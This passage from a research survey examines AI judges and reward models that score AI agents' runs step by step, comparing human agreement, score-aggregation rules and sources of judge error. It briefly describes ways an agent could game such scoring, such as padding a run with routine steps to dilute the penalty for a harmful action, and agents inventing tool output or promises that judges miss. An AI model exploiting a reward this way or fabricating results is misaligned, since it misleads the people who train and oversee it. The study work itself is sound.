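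Mohammadi also varied what the judge saw separately from what it had to do. One version of the judge saw every step but had to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to. This version still flagged every refund that the agent had made without a check or for the wrong amount. But when the agent had looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy, this version flagged only 6 of 50 runs, while the version that had to check each step flagged all 50. A judge with the same information can therefore reach different verdicts depending on what it is asked to do.

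### Agreement with people

A judge may do well on whole runs and poorly on steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that operate a computer. Its 305 tasks have about nine subgoals each, which the agent has to complete in order. For each step, people recorded which subgoal it targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. AI judges then labeled the same runs.

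The table compares the best judge, GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning setting, with human performance. The first four rows use F1, which combines the share of real cases a judge catches with the share of its flags that are right. The fifth row is the percentage of subgoals assigned the right final status. The last is 100 minus the average error in the estimated share of subgoals completed.

| Judgment | AI judge | People |
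|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal a step targets | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Whether the subgoal is feasible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Status of each subgoal at the end | 94.1 | 95.6 |
| Share of the task completed | 93.0 | 96.0 |

The judge nearly matched people on whole tasks even though it was much worse at recognizing progress. This is possible because the task score is the share of subgoals completed, and a subgoal counts as complete if the judge marks at least one step as completing it. Mistakes in labeling progress or feasibility therefore don't directly affect the task score. Good agreement on whole runs is thus weak evidence that a judge's step scores are good enough to train on.

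The rule also does not account for wasted effort. Claude Opus 5 sometimes spent more than 50 steps on actions unrelated to any subgoal but still completed every subgoal.

Some disagreements about progress have no obvious right answer. If a step adds a new function to a program but also introduces a bug, either label is defensible. Feasibility can be unclear too, because an option may seem missing until the agent opens the right submenu. But the judge's errors on feasibility were also one-sided. It called 5.1% of subgoals infeasible, compared with 15.3% for people. More reasoning widened this gap, as the judge's figure was 9.7% with reasoning switched off.

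*SeekJudge* includes a similar benchmark of 278 runs, in which people labeled all 5,634 steps as correct or wrong and also judged each run as a whole. The SeekJudge model had an F1 of 74.2 on whole runs and 38.0 on wrong steps. It identified a third of the wrong steps, and fewer than half of the steps it flagged were wrong. The two F1 scores are not directly comparable, because only about one step in eleven was wrong and rare errors are harder to find without false alarms. Still, a developer who trusts the model's verdicts on whole runs has little reason to trust its step labels as much.

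The human step labels in this benchmark already depend on the rest of the run. Annotators marked a step as wrong only if it harmed the final result or if a later step used its faulty output. They counted a detour as correct if the agent recovered from it. These labels will tend to agree with the verdict on the run because the annotators looked at the whole run before labeling each step.

### Comparing whole runs

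In other benchmarks, a judge picks the better of two runs. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of runs in which agents with the same tools worked on the same task. The runs have 2 to 64 turns, averaging about 11. Every kind of judge tested had difficulty with the benchmark, and accuracy fell sharply on long runs. Two annotators also agreed less about complex planning (0.71) than about whether an agent had properly refused a harmful request (0.86), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

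The instructions for labeling these runs combine steps differently for different tasks, so no single rule, such as the minimum or the mean, fits them all. When a user asks for something harmful, the worst unsafe episode determines the label, and good behavior elsewhere cannot make up for it. In planning tasks, inventing a tool's output earns the lowest score, while redundant calls are a milder fault. In tasks with technical failures, an agent that hits an error can still do well by diagnosing it and changing its approach.

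The benchmark can't measure how often separate scores and direct comparisons conflict, because the researchers removed such conflicts. Three AI judges first scored each run separately, and the researchers paired runs with different scores. Another AI judge then compared the two runs in each pair directly, and the researchers kept only the pairs where this comparison agreed with the scores. The discarded pairs may include cases like Varey and Kahneman's lists of discomfort ratings, which people ranked differently when they saw them side by side.

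One possible source of conflict is a preference for longer runs. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes testing for this by adding needless repeated steps to a good run and asking a judge to compare the two versions. It reports results only for written answers padded with repeated sentences. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, preferred the padded answer 7.5% of the time in English, 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. The test used only ten original answers per language, so these differences are uncertain.

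So the judge usually did not reward repetition, at least when it could compare the two versions. It is unclear whether the same would hold for agent runs. Repeated steps may be harder to dismiss than repeated sentences, since an agent sometimes has good reason to run the same test twice.

### Five ways to combine the same scores

To compare aggregation rules fairly, researchers can apply them to the same step scores and the same candidate solutions. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, did this with problems that require reading a diagram or table. Three sizes of the model InternVL2.5 wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct. Five rules then selected a solution:

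- The *geometric mean* multiplies the probabilities and takes the nth root, where n is the number of steps.
- *First error* is the position of the first wrong step divided by the number of steps.
- The *share of good steps* counts the steps that are probably correct and divides by the number of steps.
- The *streak score* adds the length of the current run of correct steps at each correct step and subtracts 1 at each wrong one.
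- The *weighted score* gives later steps more weight.

The second and third columns below apply the rules to a made-up solution with five steps, four with a 0.9 probability of being correct and one with a 0.1 probability. The streak scores are unscaled. The last three columns show the percentage of problems for which the selected solution was correct, by size of the model that wrote the solutions.

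| Rule | Error in step 2 | Error in step 5 | 8B | 26B | 38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.58 | 0.58 | 41.7 | 46.8 | 55.2 |
| First error | 0.4 | 1 | 41.3 | 46.3 | 54.7 |
| Share of good steps | 0.8 | 0.8 | 41.0 | 45.8 | 54.3 |
| Streak score | 6 | 9 | 40.7 | 45.4 | 54.0 |
| Weighted score | 0.79 | 0.63 | 39.5 | 44.0 | 52.5 |

The rules ranked in the same order for all three models, but the best and worst were never more than 3 percentage points apart. Even the worst rule improved accuracy by about 7 points over a single attempt (32.8%, 37.2% and 45.4%). For this task, having step scores mattered more than how the researchers combined them.

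The weighted score did worst at every size, although people also seem to favor good endings. An early mistake in a mathematical solution can invalidate every later step that depends on it, so giving early steps less weight makes little sense. The first-error score instead ignores everything after the first mistake. It also gives the same score to a perfect solution and one that fails only in its last step.

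The streak score violates separability. Suppose one pair of steps is right then wrong, and another is wrong then right. If a right step comes before each pair, the first pair wins 2 to 1. If a right step comes after each pair, the first pair loses 1 to 2. The streak score did slightly worse than the share of good steps, but this is not evidence that good solutions are separable. The first-error score also lets one step determine whether others count, and it did slightly better than the share.

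The comparison also does not separate the effect of a rule's form from the effect of how much information it uses. The geometric mean uses the reward model's confidence, while the share, the streak score and first error use only whether each step was probably right. The researchers did not test the sum or the minimum.

### Why SeekJudge averages and SWE-TRACE waits

The designers of two systems for training agents had to decide how step quality should affect the score of a whole run.

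*SeekJudge* puts each step into one of nine classes with fixed scores. Completing a subgoal earns 0.15, for example, making a difficult choice correctly earns 0.10, a routine step earns 0, a detour costs 0.05 and a harmful action costs 0.15. The reward for a run is

run score + 2 × (sum of step scores ÷ number of steps),

where the run score is a separate estimate of success, roughly between 0 and 1.

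Suppose an agent repeatedly makes a difficult choice correctly and then takes a detour. If the step scores were summed instead of averaged, each round would gain 0.05, so ten rounds would add 1 point after doubling, as much as the difference between certain failure and certain success. With averaging, the step scores can change the reward by at most 0.3 in either direction, however long the run is.

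But because the step scores are averaged, one bad step counts for less in a longer run. One harmful action among otherwise routine steps lowers the reward by 0.06 in a five-step run but by only 0.02 in a fifteen-step run. An agent that has made a mistake could therefore reduce the penalty by adding routine steps, unless the longer run also lowers the run score.

*SWE-TRACE* trains with a model that scores only finished runs, because its designers had data on which of two finished runs was better but no labels for single steps. They combined this score, s, with the result of the automatic tests. A run that fails the tests receives (1 − γ)s, and a run that passes receives γ + (1 − γ)s, where γ is between 1/2 and 1. If γ is 0.8, failed runs receive between 0 and 0.2 and successful runs between 0.8 and 1. Successful runs therefore always rank above failed ones, and the quality of the process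 only affects the ranking of runs with the same result. A single number can express this strict priority because s has a fixed upper limit.

After training, the agent also uses the same scoring model to choose its next action. The model scores the unfinished run with each possible action added, and the agent favors higher-scoring actions. This assumes that a model trained to compare finished runs can also identify promising unfinished ones. Nikulkov's tests on half-finished responses showed that reward models trained on complete answers often can't do this.

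### Valuing a state for what it leads to

A judge's step scores might fit its preferences among outcomes even if the judge never adds anything up. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested language models for this kind of consistency. They asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and calculated utilities from the choices. They then used short scenarios in which an earlier state, such as working hard, makes a later one, such as a promotion, more or less likely. They checked whether a model's utilities for the earlier states matched the values of the outcomes those states tend to produce, and found a closer match in larger models.

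A forward-looking step score needs this kind of consistency. A model that values hard work mainly because it leads to promotion is judging the state by its promise, in Xi and colleagues' sense. But the scenarios connect single states to single outcomes, so they don't test whether a model's preferences among items fit its preferences among bundles or sequences of those items. A model could pass this test and still rank the same two steps in opposite orders in different plans.

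### Three causes of disagreement

If a judge rates the steps of run A higher than those of run B but prefers run B as a whole, possible causes include noise, missing context and a real failure of separability.

*Noise* means that the judge would give a different answer if asked again. Repeating the question or swapping the order of two options reveals it. KC's judge gave the same verdict in both orders on only 63% of the English pairs and 48% of the Swahili ones. But some errors are consistent biases, which averaging repeated answers cannot remove. When Mohammadi took a majority vote among three answers from the step-checking judge, it missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of these cases none of the three answers had flagged the run.

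Repeating a question in one session can also underestimate the noise. Mohammadi ran the reply-only judge again two months later with newer software and a slightly different output format. The new format made no difference in a direct check, but the judge gave the same verdict as before on only 289 of the 400 runs.

*Missing context* means the step judge lacks information that affects the step's value. Mohammadi's design isolates this cause well, because a judge that reads identical text in two cases can tell them apart only by chance. Wang, Guan and colleagues measured the effect by varying how many earlier steps their reward model was given. Its F1 on steps was 63.5 with no earlier steps, 66.7 with the last four and 67.5 with all of them. Without the image, F1 fell to 54.9.

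Other designs don't separate the effects of missing context from plain error by the judge. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), AI judges looked for errors in each step taken by customer-support and data-analysis agents. The judges saw only the run up to that step, while the human reviewers of their criticisms saw the whole run. The reviewers agreed with the best judge about 88% of the time on where an error was and about 65% of the time on why it was an error. Some of the criticisms they rejected may have been sensible given what the judge could see. The reviewers also examined only steps that a judge had flagged, so the results don't show how many errors the judges missed.

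Giving the judge the whole run doesn't guarantee that it will use the relevant part. *SeekJudge* tested this on 123 runs in which a single screenshot was enough to decide whether the agent had succeeded. The judge always received that screenshot, but adding others from the same run lowered its F1 from 68 to 61 and led it to accept more failed runs. Adding the same amount of meaningless image data did not lower F1, so the drop came from the competing content rather than the length of the input.

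A *failure of separability*, where the better of two steps in one run is the worse one in another, would remain even if the judge were consistent and fully informed. None of these tests can identify this cause, because none has the judge compare the same two steps in different runs. Mohammadi came closest by putting the same type of fault into different situations. Skipping the eligibility check still gave the right result for a full refund but led to the wrong amount when the customer owed a restocking fee. However, a fault is a bad step everywhere, so the situation can change how much harm it does but can't make it the better choice.

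### A test that would isolate separability

A suitable test needs four complete runs that combine two versions of one step with two versions of everything else. One task that provides them is keeping two backups on different drives, one made at noon and the other at midnight. The run AB, for example, uses drive A at noon and drive B at midnight. The judge compares AA with AB and then BA with BB, so only the midnight step differs within each comparison. If the judge applies the goal correctly, it will prefer drive B at midnight in the first comparison and drive A in the second.

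The tester also has to rule out the other two causes. To rule out missing context, the tester shows the judge both runs in full and checks that it can identify which drive had the noon copy. The tester can also hide the noon step, which makes the two comparisons look identical. A consistent judge will then choose the same drive both times, even though it would reverse its choice if it saw that step.

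The tester repeats each comparison in both orders to rule out noise. Suppose a judge has the same underlying preference in both comparisons but gives the opposite answer 10% of the time. If the tester asks each question once, the two answers will differ 18% of the time by chance. If the tester takes the majority of five independent answers to each question, the two majorities will differ less than 2% of the time.

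The test also needs a control task, because a judge might reverse its choice for no good reason. The goal in the control could be to use the more reliable drive each time. If drive B is more reliable, B is the right choice in both comparisons. A judge that reverses its choice in the first task but not in the control is responding to the goal. A judge that reverses in both has inconsistent preferences, and one that reverses in neither may be scoring steps without regard to the rest of the plan. All four runs have the same length, so a preference for longer runs can't affect the result.

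For realistic tasks, the tester could replace one step and replay the rest, as Mohammadi did. It is hard to find steps that are better in some runs and worse in others but don't change what the agent does next. One candidate is saving a copy of a file before editing it, which helps if a later step damages the file and otherwise wastes a little time.

Finding no reversals would not prove that step scores can be added to rank whole plans, as the examples with four grades of step and with five optional steps showed. The tester should therefore also collect the judge's comparisons among many plans and use a linear program to check whether any set of step scores reproduces them all.
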